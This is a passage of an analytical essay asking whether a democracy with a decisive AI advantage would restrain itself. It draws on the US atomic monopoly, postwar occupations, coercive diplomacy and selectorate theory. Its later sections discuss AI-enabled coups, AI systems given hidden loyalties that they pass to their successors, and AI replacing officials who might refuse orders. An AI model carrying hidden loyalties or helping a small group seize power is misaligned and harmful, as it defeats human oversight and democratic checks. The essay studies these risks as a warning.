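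The United States would also have struggled to deliver its bombs. Battle (2026) reports in *Atomic Cowboys* that Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, had only 22 suitable aircraft in 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, kept the bombs and told the military very little about them. Air force planners assumed they would have at least 100, but the commission had barely 50 in June 1948. Crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some targets, and their information about those targets was often out of date.

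In October 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought that 150 bombs would be enough to defeat the Soviet Union, according to PBS. Another estimate was 400. Even a successful attack might not have ended the war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 military study of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The report estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might make the Soviet people more willing to fight. By Battle's count, the Soviet Union and its allies had 250 divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 on the Western side, and could have overrun much of western Europe.

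So the monopoly was not a decisive advantage. The harm that the target could inflict in return (*c* in the earlier condition) was still very large, although America's allies would have suffered most of it.

American diplomats gained little from the bomb. President Harry Truman expected it to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, but Joseph Stalin responded with hostility. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov kept stalling. Gregg Herken's *The winning weapon* (1988) uses official documents to explain why such pressure did not produce Soviet concessions. Truman later suggested that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to use the bomb, but *The Limited Power of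 Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) points out that he never made the threat.

### The Baruch Plan

The American government also offered to give up its monopoly. Andrew Brown recounts that in November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep atomic power to itself. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production in every country, starting with uranium mines, and would send inspectors anywhere. The great powers could not use their vetoes to protect a country that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

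The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. Under Baruch's plan, which put control first, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs. It would also have had to trust a United Nations in which most members sided with the Americans. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and might have rejected any plan that stopped it.

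The Baruch Plan is evidence that a democratic government will consider putting its most powerful weapon under international control. But the United States was offering to give up a nuclear monopoly it expected to lose eventually, and it would have kept its advantage until all other states had complied. A state that expected its AI advantage to be permanent would have less reason to make even this offer.

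Much weaker people experienced American power differently in those years. In March 1946 the US Navy moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to test atomic bombs there, and radioactive contamination has prevented a lasting return. Denmark did better. When it declined an American offer of $100 million in gold for Greenland, made in December 1946, the United States settled for military bases. The United States wanted Denmark, a European democracy, as an ally, whereas the Bikinians had no state and nothing to bargain with.

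### Why nobody started a preventive war

A preventive war is an attack on a rival before it becomes more dangerous. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), lists the people Quester counts as advocates of such a war against the Soviet Union. They include Winston Churchill, the American generals Leslie Groves and Curtis LeMay, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell was prepared to carry out a one-sided nuclear war to prevent a later one in which both sides had the bomb.

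According to Gentile, the board that evaluated the Bikini tests concluded in a December 1947 report that only offensive measures would generally work as a defence against atomic attack, and that the United States should be ready to strike first. The Joint Chiefs marked these conclusions for Truman's attention and agreed that he should consider the change in policy, but he did not adopt it.

In August 1950, a year after the US nuclear monopoly ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for Americans to be willing to start a war to secure peace. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post. On 1 September Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950).

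Quester's explanation for this restraint is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also concludes that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason. Quester taught at Maryland, so the study may not be independent support. Gentile gives weight to both the ideal of never throwing the first punch and uncertainty about what would justify an attack.

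Lack of means explains much of America's restraint until about 1949, but less after that. By Gartner's figures, the United States had 369 bombs in 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the Americans still did not attack. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that senior officials took preventive war seriously into the early 1950s. But NSC-68, the policy paper that set out America's Cold War strategy in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because bombing alone probably would not make the Soviet leaders surrender.

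American leaders had both moral and practical reasons not to attack, so they never had to choose between the two. A clear test of moral restraint would need a government that was sure an attack would succeed with little loss, and still refused. American officials also felt less urgency because Truman's advisers wrongly predicted that a Soviet bomb was a generation away.

Institutions helped restrain the United States by keeping control of atomic weapons away from the generals. The Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs, and a 1948 policy reserved the decision to use them for the president. But neither arrangement gave Congress or the courts a veto over an atomic attack, so restraint depended heavily on Truman's judgement. Both were forms of civilian control over the military, which a one-party state can also have.

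Americans' moral objection was also specifically to starting a war, which is narrower than a general concern for foreign lives. Their government had burned Japanese cities and dropped two atomic bombs during a war that Japan had started with the United States. If AI let a state disarm a rival in an afternoon and kill few people, its leaders could argue that they weren't starting a war in that sense.

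### Two kinds of occupation

The occupation of Germany after 1945 is the closest thing to a direct comparison of how democracies and autocracies rule helpless foreigners, because both occupied parts of the same defeated country at the same time.

American occupation policy began harshly but soon changed. Germans in the American zone voted in local elections in January 1946, Marshall Plan aid began arriving in 1948, and the three western zones became a self-governing democracy in 1949. In Japan, American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week, but women voted for the first time in 1946. The occupation ended in 1952, although the United States kept Okinawa for another 20 years.

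The Soviet Union dismantled much of the industry in its occupation zone of Germany and shipped it east. It forced the Social Democrats there to merge with the Communists in 1946 and used tanks to crush an uprising there in 1953. The economist Paul Marer estimated that the Soviet Union took about $14 billion from eastern Europe as a whole in the first decade after the war, roughly as much as the United States gave western Europe under the Marshall Plan.

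This is some of the best evidence for preferring a democratic winner. If every outside state expected to be treated like West Germany or Japan, few would worry about an American victory. But the occupiers differed in more than regime type. Germany had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens and destroyed much of the country, so the Soviet Union had far more reason to want revenge and reparations. The United States was rich, had suffered little damage at home, and wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union. Its policy towards Germany became more generous as that rivalry grew.

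France complicates the comparison. It was a democracy that Germany had invaded and plundered, and at first it treated its occupation zone much more harshly than the Americans treated theirs. It also separated the coal-rich Saar from Germany, tied it to the French economy, and returned it only in 1957, after its residents voted against a plan to keep it separate.

The Soviet Union did not treat all its neighbours alike. Finland lost territory, paid reparations and avoided policies that might provoke Moscow, but it kept its elections and its private economy. The *Historical Trends on Preemption* study suggests that Franklin Roosevelt and his advisers expected this arrangement across eastern Europe, and that the Cold War followed when Stalin went further. Finland had inflicted heavy losses on the Soviet army in 1939 and 1940, which probably made it look hard to rule. Yugoslavia also escaped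 Soviet control after its leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948.

In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, although he had several hundred thousand troops in the region. He had practical reasons, because the Soviet economy was failing and he wanted better relations with the West. But he could have used the troops, and the Soviet Union was not yet a democracy. Who led the Soviet regime made a great difference to people in other countries.

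### Britain's navy and China's neighbours

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, no other navy could challenge Britain's. Britain returned Java to the Dutch and several captured colonies to France, partly because it wanted stable neighbours in Europe. It also used its ships against the slave trade, at considerable expense. But it later acquired the largest colonial empire in history, and it fought China from 1839 to 1842 after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Britain made China open five ports, pay an indemnity and give up Hong Kong.

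Britain was only partly democratic, since most men and all women lacked the vote, but it had an elected parliament that could bring down a government. In 1840 a motion criticising the government over China failed in the House of Commons by nine votes. In 1857, after the navy had bombarded Canton, the Commons condemned the government's policy. This was the kind of check that proponents of democratic institutions hope for, but Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, then called an election, campaigned on the dispute and won.

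Other European powers' main protection against Britain was that ships could not conquer them. Britain's army was small, and Bismarck supposedly joked that if it landed in Germany, he would have the police arrest it. A state with an AI-run army and navy would not have this weakness.

Imperial China shows that an autocracy can also leave weaker neighbours largely alone. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), the political scientist David Kang counts only two major wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. Korea's kings acknowledged the Chinese emperor's superiority and sent tribute, but governed their own country. But China occupied Vietnam for 20 years in the fifteenth century, the Manchus invaded Korea twice shortly before they conquered China, and in the 1750s their Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, a people of the western steppe. Chinese rulers spared neighbours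 who accepted China's superior rank and shared much of its culture, similar to how democracies have tended to spare states they recognise as liberal.

### Can a democracy tie its own hands?

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a reason why a dominant democracy might restrain itself. A state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone, including itself. By accepting limits, it persuades weaker states to cooperate, and the institutions may continue to serve it after its power has declined. Ikenberry thinks democracies can commit to such limits more convincingly because foreigners can see how they make decisions and can lobby their legislatures and officials, and because a democratic government finds it hard to abandon a treaty suddenly. His main example is the American-led order after 1945, including NATO and the International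 Monetary Fund.

Some of America's later conduct fits this account. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have let the United States keep its naval base at Subic Bay. The United States left the following year, even though it was the world's only superpower and the Philippines was its former colony. In 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and the United States changed its plans.

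Randall Schweller replied to Ikenberry in 2001 that the Soviet threat explained American restraint better than democratic institutions did, and that the institutions did little to bind the United States when it cared about the outcome. The design of the institutions partly supports him, since the United States has a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes to block major decisions at the International Monetary Fund. In 2003 it invaded Iraq after failing to get the Security Council's approval. The United States lost support by acting alone, as Ikenberry's defenders can point out, but a state with a decisive advantage would need that support much less.

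By Ikenberry's own reasoning, a state with a decisive AI advantage might not accept limits on its power. Suppose a state gains 10 units of benefit a year from domination but uses up 4 of them on enforcement, and its superiority will last only ten years. It gains 60 in all. If it instead accepts rules that bring it 5 a year for 30 years, it gains 150. But if AI removed the burden of enforcement and made the state's superiority permanent, domination would bring it 300 over the same 30 years. A democracy would still be better able to bind itself to rules, but it would have less reason to do so.

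In "Unrest Assured" (2011), Nuno Monteiro expects a sole great power to fight often. He calculates that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of its history but more than a quarter of its total time at war. He argues that a small state in a dispute with the only great power has no powerful protector. The small state may try to protect itself, for example by building nuclear weapons, and even a great power that only wants to preserve the existing order may attack to stop it. His argument doesn't depend on regime type, so it would apply equally to a dominant autocracy.

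The evidence comes from one country over two decades, and about 11 of its 13 years at war came after the September 11 attacks. Without the attacks, the United States might have had a fairly peaceful record. William Wohlforth, who argued in 1999 that a world with one superpower would be stable, could also point out that no great powers fought each other in this period. Monteiro's theory also depends on small states being able to resist. A government facing a state with a decisive advantage might see no point in defying it, or in starting a weapons programme that it could destroy at once.

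### How much a few cases can prove

We could judge the three cases with elected governments mild and the Soviet case harsh, though that would be generous to Britain. But if regime type had no effect and exactly one of the four cases was harsh, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the autocracy. Researchers usually want that chance to be at most one in twenty. Two of the four cases are also the same country, so they provide less evidence than four separate countries would.

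In these cases, wealth and geography match how states behaved as closely as regime type does. Britain and the United States were rich trading nations protected by the sea, and could profit from other countries without ruling them. The Soviet Union was poorer, and armies had repeatedly invaded Russia across eastern Europe. Either difference could explain why it demanded more control. The United States was more willing to remove governments in nearby Central America than in western Europe, which suggests that distance mattered.

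The strong states also had rivals or expected to have them, as in nearly all the earlier evidence. Britain worried about France and Russia, the United States and the Soviet Union worried about each other, and the United States still faced a nuclear-armed Russia after 1991.

### What superiority buys

Threats are much more numerous than dominant states, so researchers can study them statistically. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), uses Sechser's data on 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers that had nuclear weapons when the target had none succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for all other challengers. Challengers without nuclear weapons succeeded 32 per cent of the time.

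These are raw rates. When Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional military power, the stakes and other influences, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. So nuclear weapons may not have made threats less effective, but they don't seem to have helped. In 1968 North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and ignored American threats. In the 1980s South Africa, which had secretly built nuclear weapons, threatened several weak neighbours over their support for the African National Congress, but failed to make them comply.

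They attribute the failures to the limits of what nuclear weapons can achieve and the consequences of using them. A nuclear strike can destroy a city but cannot free hostages or capture a province intact. It would also provoke sanctions and hostile alliances, and might encourage other countries to build their own bombs. The target knows that a state making demands seldom has enough at stake to accept these consequences.

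Weak states often resisted threats, but this did not keep them safe, and they often lost what they were defending. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats includes seven that the United States made between 1989 and 2001, against Panama, Iraq, the Bosnian Serbs, Serbia and Afghanistan. The United States attacked all five targets. Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, refused to give up power, and American troops removed him.

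The reviews in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020) raise other problems. Kyle Beardsley notes that strong states may demand more, so their success rate can make them look less effective even when they gain more. A state that demands 50 and gets it 30 per cent of the time gains 15 on average, while one that demands 10 and gets it half the time gains only 5. Dan Reiter adds that there have been very few open nuclear threats, and compares nuclear weapons to a traffic officer's gun, which has little to do with why drivers obey.

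*Compelling with the Bomb*, by Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser, finds that only 6 of the 50 threats made by nuclear-armed challengers in these data involved a nuclear threat. It identifies ten real cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened nuclear attack, and counts three as successes: the threat against Japan in 1945, the threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

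Their explanation is that a government that knows its opponent has the bomb will usually avoid a confrontation unless it cares a great deal about the issue. Governments that still enter a crisis are therefore unusually determined, so the opponent's arsenal does little to predict who will give way. But if the threat comes as a surprise, the target has not had a chance to avoid the confrontation, and a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), uses Japan's surrender as the main example. That case is hard to interpret because Japan was already losing badly and the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima.

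### Why weak states resist

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a weak state fears further demands because giving in once may earn it a reputation for doing so. The challenger could compensate with a payment or a smaller demand, but a strong challenger is likely to underestimate how much compensation the weak state needs.

Suppose a weak state would lose 10 directly by agreeing to a demand, and expects to lose another 25 because the damage to its reputation would invite later demands. It would lose only 30 by fighting, so it fights. The challenger wrongly estimates the reputational loss at 10, so it expects the weak state to accept a total loss of 20 rather than fight. Had it estimated that loss correctly, it could have avoided the war by adding a payment of 6, which would have reduced the loss from agreeing to 29.

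Sechser uses the example of Finland. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish territory near Leningrad and a naval base, and offered a larger but less valuable area in exchange. Finland refused, partly because it feared what would come next, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory, more than Stalin had originally demanded, but kept its independence.

A decisive AI advantage would weaken most of these reasons for resisting. Robots and drones could capture a port or free hostages without destroying the surrounding city, so the winner could make threats it was willing to carry out. Other countries might still object to an attack, but could not punish it. Resistance would no longer discourage further demands if the winner could overcome it with almost no loss or effort. In the example, if the weak state would lose 100 by fighting instead of 30, it would agree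 and lose 35, even though it expected more demands.

AI might also make nuclear threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) study what makes such threats credible. National Affairs' *Credible threats* summarises survey experiments in which British members of parliament and members of the public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia. Automating a nuclear threat made it more credible and could make respondents more willing to back down. Automated nuclear threats are an extremely dangerous way to gain influence, and a state with a decisive advantage wouldn't need them.

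The period just after a state gained its advantage could be especially dangerous. By Downes and Glaser's reasoning, a government might enter a dispute without knowing about a secret AI capability and give in when it found out. But it might refuse to believe in a capability it had never seen, and the stronger state would then have to demonstrate it or attack. Once everyone understood the advantage, most governments would probably concede before being threatened.

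A few rulers would still refuse a much stronger state's demands. Noriega had little reason to give up power when told to, because he would have lost nearly as much by complying as by resisting. A state with a decisive AI advantage would face the same refusal if it wanted to replace a government, but it could remove the ruler with far less risk to its own soldiers than the United States accepted in Panama, where 23 American soldiers died.

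## How AI could weaken the restraints on a democratic leader

An elected leader has to worry about the deaths and taxes a war would bring because voters dislike both and can remove her. AI could weaken that restraint either by reducing those deaths and taxes so much that voters no longer object, or by letting the leader stay in office without most voters' support.

### Wars that voters do not pay for

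Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens would hesitate to start a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting trips during a war, so he may start one for trivial reasons. Voting matters in this argument because the voters bear the burdens of war. If machines do the fighting and other people pay the taxes, voters are in much the same position as Kant's monarch.

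Caverley (2014) argues in *Democratic Militarism* that the median voter, the person in the middle when all voters are ranked by income, will support some wars that cost the country more than they are worth. She does so because under most tax systems she pays less than an equal share of the cost, since a few very high incomes pull the average above the median.

Suppose a war costs an average of 100 per person and brings each person a benefit of 80. If everyone paid equally, voters would reject it. But if taxes are proportional to income and the median voter earns half the average, she pays 50, for a net gain of 30. If she earns only a tenth of the average, she pays 10 and would support a war that brought her a benefit of as little as 11. AI could reduce the median voter's share of the cost in this way if it moved most income from workers to the owners of machines and the government taxed those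 owners.

Replacing soldiers with equipment also shifts more of the burden of war onto the rich. A family that loses a son bears that loss itself, but a government can pay for a lost drone out of taxes that fall mainly on the rich. Caverley concludes that the median voter can be at least as aggressive as a despot if someone else pays for the war.

He reports that democracies took part in less than 15 per cent of new international interventions from 1960 to 1989 and 24 per cent in the 1990s. From 2000 to 2009 they were involved in 30 of 69 new conflicts, or 43 per cent. This rise fits the theory, but there were also many more democracies after the Cold War, so their share would probably have risen even if each had been no more willing to fight.

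Polls give more direct evidence that governments can shield voters from a war. In September 1957, 51 per cent of French respondents called the Algerian war the most important problem for France, but only 9 per cent called it the most important for themselves and their families. Over roughly the previous two years, France had increased its troops in Algeria two and a half times and its spending on the war nearly eightfold. It exempted much of the middle class from service and left most of the dangerous work to professionals and Algerian recruits. In 2011, after a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives.

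American forces have since come to rely even more on firepower. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, aircraft released about 27,000 weapons in support of about 160,000 troops, or one for every six soldiers. In Iraq and Syria in 2015, they released about 6.5 for every soldier. Caverley gave these figures in his reply to Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, a discussion of his book. He also reported that democracies with equipment-heavy militaries were more likely to use or threaten force to change the status quo, and that he found no such pattern among non-democracies. If that is right, automation could remove a restraint that democracies have and autocracies lack. However, democracies that already plan to intervene abroad may buy more equipment, which would produce the same pattern.

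David Lake, who introduced the discussion, points out that studies of other policies have found little support for the economic model behind the theory. The model predicts that voters will use their majority to tax the rich and benefit themselves, but payroll and consumption taxes fall on everyone, and rich people can influence policy in ways other than voting. He also thinks autocracies probably remain more aggressive, because a dictator and his supporters can shift the burdens of war onto the poor. If he is right, less burdensome wars would make a democratic winner more dangerous than democracies have been, though perhaps still less dangerous than an autocratic one.

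Elizabeth Saunders, another contributor, questions whether voters push for war at all. Most pay little attention to foreign policy and take their views from political leaders. Caverley accepts that a weaker version of his theory, in which voters who bear no costs let the leader do as she likes, may be more plausible. The leader's behaviour would then be less predictable to outsiders, but not necessarily more aggressive, because a cautious leader would remain cautious while an aggressive one would meet less resistance.

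### Drones and public support for force

In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) tested how Americans react when an attack puts none of their own soldiers at risk. Respondents read a news story about a planned attack using either drones, manned aircraft or ground troops. Both Democrats and Republicans supported drone strikes more than ground attacks. The choice of weapon affected support about as much as the chance of success or the likelihood of civilian deaths did. Walsh and Schulzke considered this effect too small to cause a major change in how often the United States goes to war. The dissertation *Prone to Drone* likewise found that people thought drones were less risky than ground forces and were therefore more willing to support force.

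But respondents who read about drones may also guess that leaders chose them because ground troops would be in unusual danger, and their answers could reflect that guess. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) told respondents in three experiments that the weather had determined the choice. Support was no higher for drones than for ground troops.

This is a better test of how drones themselves affect public opinion, and it counts against Caverley. But it also weakens Kant's argument, because if voters are as willing to send troops as drones, the danger to those troops was not restraining voters much. These were limited attacks, though, and the threat of heavy losses may restrain voters more. After the Tet offensive of 1968 caused many American casualties in Vietnam, 37 per cent of Americans in a Harris poll were concerned about a son or husband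 being drafted.

Walsh and Schulzke also found two limits on public support for using force. Respondents preferred to try a peaceful alternative first when one was available, and drones did not change this. They also cared a good deal about foreign civilians. In an experiment about strikes in Yemen, support fell more when planners could not be sure of hitting only fighters than when the target posed less of a threat to the United States.

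Another comparison is more relevant to AI. Some respondents read about a precise attack by a manned aircraft and others about an equally precise attack by an unmanned one. Those who read about the unmanned attack were willing to pay more compensation to the families of civilians it killed. Respondents seemed to have more sympathy for foreigners when none of their own people were in danger. Automation could therefore raise *n*, the reluctance to wrong people who cannot retaliate, while lowering *c*, the harm a war does to the attacker.

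That sympathy might give little protection to a country that surrenders without a fight. Respondents objected to killing civilians, but a state with a decisive advantage could take over a port or dictate a trade treaty without killing any.

### Why leaders want fewer supporters

Voters' opinions restrain a leader only while she needs their votes. In selectorate theory, she would prefer to need fewer supporters. The leader in the earlier examples has a selectorate of 2,000 and a winning coalition of 1,000. She keeps her supporters' loyalty by spending 20 on a public good worth 0.1 to each citizen. With a coalition of only 100, she could instead give each supporter 0.1 in cash, spending 10 and keeping the other 10.

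Most of her present supporters would oppose this. Even if she divided the full 20 among the remaining 100, giving each 0.2, a supporter with a one-in-ten chance of being kept could expect only 0.02, much less than the 0.1 he gets now. But a supporter who knew he would be kept would see his benefits double. The leader therefore has an incentive to choose her 100 people quietly and promise them a share, and she needs those 100 to be able to overrule the other 900.

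In most countries the government needs its people's work, which limits how far a leader can repress them. *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) argues that a free press and the freedom to meet help an economy grow but also help people organise against the government. A leader who takes those freedoms away is safer from revolt but collects less tax. Suppose repression reduces her tax revenue from 100 to 60. If tax is her only income, she loses 40 per cent of it. If she also receives 900 from oil wells that need few workers, her total falls from 1,000 to 960, a loss of only 4 per cent.

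The evidence from oil is mixed. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a conference paper on automation and the survival of democracy, cites research that found oil-based economies more likely to slide into authoritarian rule. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries over long periods and found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

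Oil replaced part of the Norwegian government's tax revenue, but the government still needed people to staff the army, the courts and the tax office. AI could replace a government's taxpayers, soldiers and officials within the same few years.

### Replacing soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Election law sets the size of a democratic leader's winning coalition. To ignore that law, she needs a different group of supporters, the people whose cooperation it takes to rule by force. That group is normally large, which is one reason elections survive, but it shrinks as AI takes over its members' jobs.

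Replacing soldiers may be the clearest way AI could weaken the restraints on a leader. Governments that needed mass armies often gave people the vote in return for military service, and von Knebel notes that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The troops did not, and within hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. If the troops had been robots that obeyed every order, they might have removed the lawmakers before the vote.

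In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described how officials quietly restrain leaders and how AI could weaken that restraint. If a president orders mass surveillance of doubtful legality, officials can ask questions, delay or refuse. A leader who replaces those officials with AI trained to follow instructions no longer depends on hundreds or thousands of people who might object. She could justify the replacement as a way to save money.

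The last group is taxpayers. If AI systems do most of the work, a government can live on taxes from data centres and their owners, or own the data centres itself. It then has much less to lose by making its citizens poorer or less educated. Von Knebel adds that the owners of such assets may turn against democracy too. Rich people who can move their wealth abroad have less to fear from voters, because taxing them too heavily will drive their money away. Owners of assets that are hard to move, such as oil fields and perhaps large data centres, have more reason to want a government that voters do not control.

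Von Knebel's paper reviews existing research and does not estimate how likely any of this is. He acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. He also describes how AI could have the opposite effect. If cheap autonomous weapons spread widely, governments might again need to keep the public content because angry citizens would be dangerous. The drawback is that terrorists and criminals would have the weapons too.

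Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could take power outright in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Past coups needed many soldiers and officials to help, or at least not to intervene, but AI could do their work. Leaders could openly deploy military and government AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone involved in building an AI could also give it a hidden loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems it helps design. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

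These possibilities apply to company executives as well as to presidents, so the person who controls a democracy's decisive advantage might never have won an election. The public might also have no warning. Davidson told Gultasli that he worries most about software improvements, because they need no new buildings or chips and outsiders may not notice them. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that within five years AI systems will start improving their successors in a rapidly accelerating cycle.

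### Would democracy end by default?

Some writers go further and argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, because it would destroy the balance in which no person or agency can overpower all the others. They think democracy might survive if AI improved slowly and many groups controlled it, so that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. It might also survive if the AI itself refused orders that violate people's rights.

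Giving many groups powerful AI also gives more people the chance to misuse it. An AI that protects democracy against everyone, including its own developers, would be hard to correct if they made a mistake in designing it.

The argument is convincing if one person or small group has sole control of a superintelligence, but that is a large assumption. If several companies and agencies have systems of similar strength, none of them can defeat the rest so easily. A legislature that acts early could also require that control be divided in this way.

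*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that democracies spread when guns made ordinary people militarily important and states needed willing taxpayers to fund their wars. Robot soldiers could follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and a government might be able to identify dissenters cheaply and ignore mass protests easily.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. Infantry with pikes, longbows and early guns had overcome armoured horsemen by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries. If weapons alone did not create democracy, a change in weapons may not destroy it. Von Knebel also reports that countries with heavily armed citizens today are not noticeably more democratic.

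The other objection is that force alone can't run a country. Even a government that only wants mines and robots has to protect them from sabotage by people nearby. A reader argued that no number of machines could do this against a truly hostile population without killing or driving out most of it. The disagreement was then about whether a government would be willing to do that. Most governments probably would not do it to their own citizens, but MacDonald's colonial cases show that states have been more willing to use such methods on foreigners. The objection is therefore more reassuring about democracy at home than about a democracy's treatment of outsiders.

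### A democracy that narrows after it wins

Suppose a state is a full democracy when it gains a decisive AI advantage. Over the next five years, its government replaces most soldiers and officials with AI and funds itself with revenue from automated industry. Elections continue, but the leader controls the electoral commission and the main media, and she needs only a tenth as many supporters as before. Political change can be much faster than this. In January 1933, Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany at the head of a coalition government, and by July the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

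The table applies the numbers from the earlier examples, and assumes that the selectorate still has 2,000 members.

| | Coalition of 1,000 | Coalition of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each supporter's share of spoils worth 20 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| What supporters prefer: the cash, or a public good worth 0.1 each | The public good | The cash |
| Smallest spoils that make a war worthwhile if it costs each citizen 0.05 | 50 | 5 |
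| What a supporter loses by defecting | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Most the leader would pay for a foreign base worth 0.1 to each supporter | 100 | 10 |

The prediction about plunder changes most. A war for spoils of 20 was not worthwhile for the original democracy's supporters, but it is for the 100 who remain. They would back a war for a tenth of the spoils it used to take, or for even less if the government makes everyone else pay for it. A poor country with valuable minerals seemed safer under a democratic winner, but it would lose that advantage.

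The leader is also less willing to pay for cooperation. A foreign government with 100 supporters, each of whom would lose 0.5 if it hosted the base, would want at least 50. The original democracy could have paid that, but the narrower regime will pay no more than 10. It can buy cooperation only from the narrowest dictatorships, and has to threaten other governments or go without the base.

Other democracies lose some of their protection as well. In the estimates by Altman and colleagues, the risk of war between two countries depends almost entirely on how democratic the less democratic one is, so once the dominant state is less democratic than its neighbours, their own institutions no longer protect them much. The explanations for the democratic peace support the same conclusion. Voters who think it wrong to attack a fellow democracy cannot stop a leader who doesn't need their support, and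 an opposition without a realistic chance of winning power cannot punish her for an unjust war.

Promises of restraint would also become less reliable. A legislature that once had a real veto over attacks might still exist, but most of its members would owe their seats to the leader. This would be a case of Patell and Guest's type shift problem, in which a government's intentions change after it has made a promise. The danger might then grow with time. Valenzuela Correa and Smith found that new autocrats start disputes about as often as democrats do, but become less cautious the longer they stay in power.

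Shrinking the leader's coalition from 1,000 supporters to 100 does not change how much she fears defeat, because her decisive advantage had already removed any reason to fear it. A few other countries might even be better off with the smaller coalition, because the 100 insiders have less interest in wars that only benefit the public, such as a campaign to remove a distant government that ordinary voters feared. The dominant state might stop paying attention to a country with nothing worth taking.

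The leader's own citizens fare badly, because the 900 former supporters now matter to her about as little as foreigners do, except that they live nearby and could cause trouble. Recovery would also be hard. Von Knebel cites research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who found that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breaking down once they start becoming more autocratic. Wealth makes this decline less likely to start, but does not seem to help afterwards.

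This possibility makes racing harder to justify. In the earlier example, racing was worthwhile only if *D*, the gap between the two kinds of winner, was more than a quarter of the loss from catastrophe. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a victorious democracy narrows until it treats outsiders as an autocracy would. Racing then adds only 12 percentage points, instead of 20, to the chance of a winner that is still democratic when it uses its advantage, so *D* has to be more than two-fifths of the loss from catastrophe.

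### Keeping the restraints

Making voters pay for wars again is difficult. Christopher Coyne, another contributor to the discussion with Caverley, suggests making war cost the median voter more. A government could, for example, have to fund every military operation with a special tax on all adults. In 1968 the United States added 10 per cent to income tax bills, partly to pay for the war in Vietnam. But if conquering a small country costs almost nothing, each adult will owe almost nothing, and the tax will give voters little reason to object.

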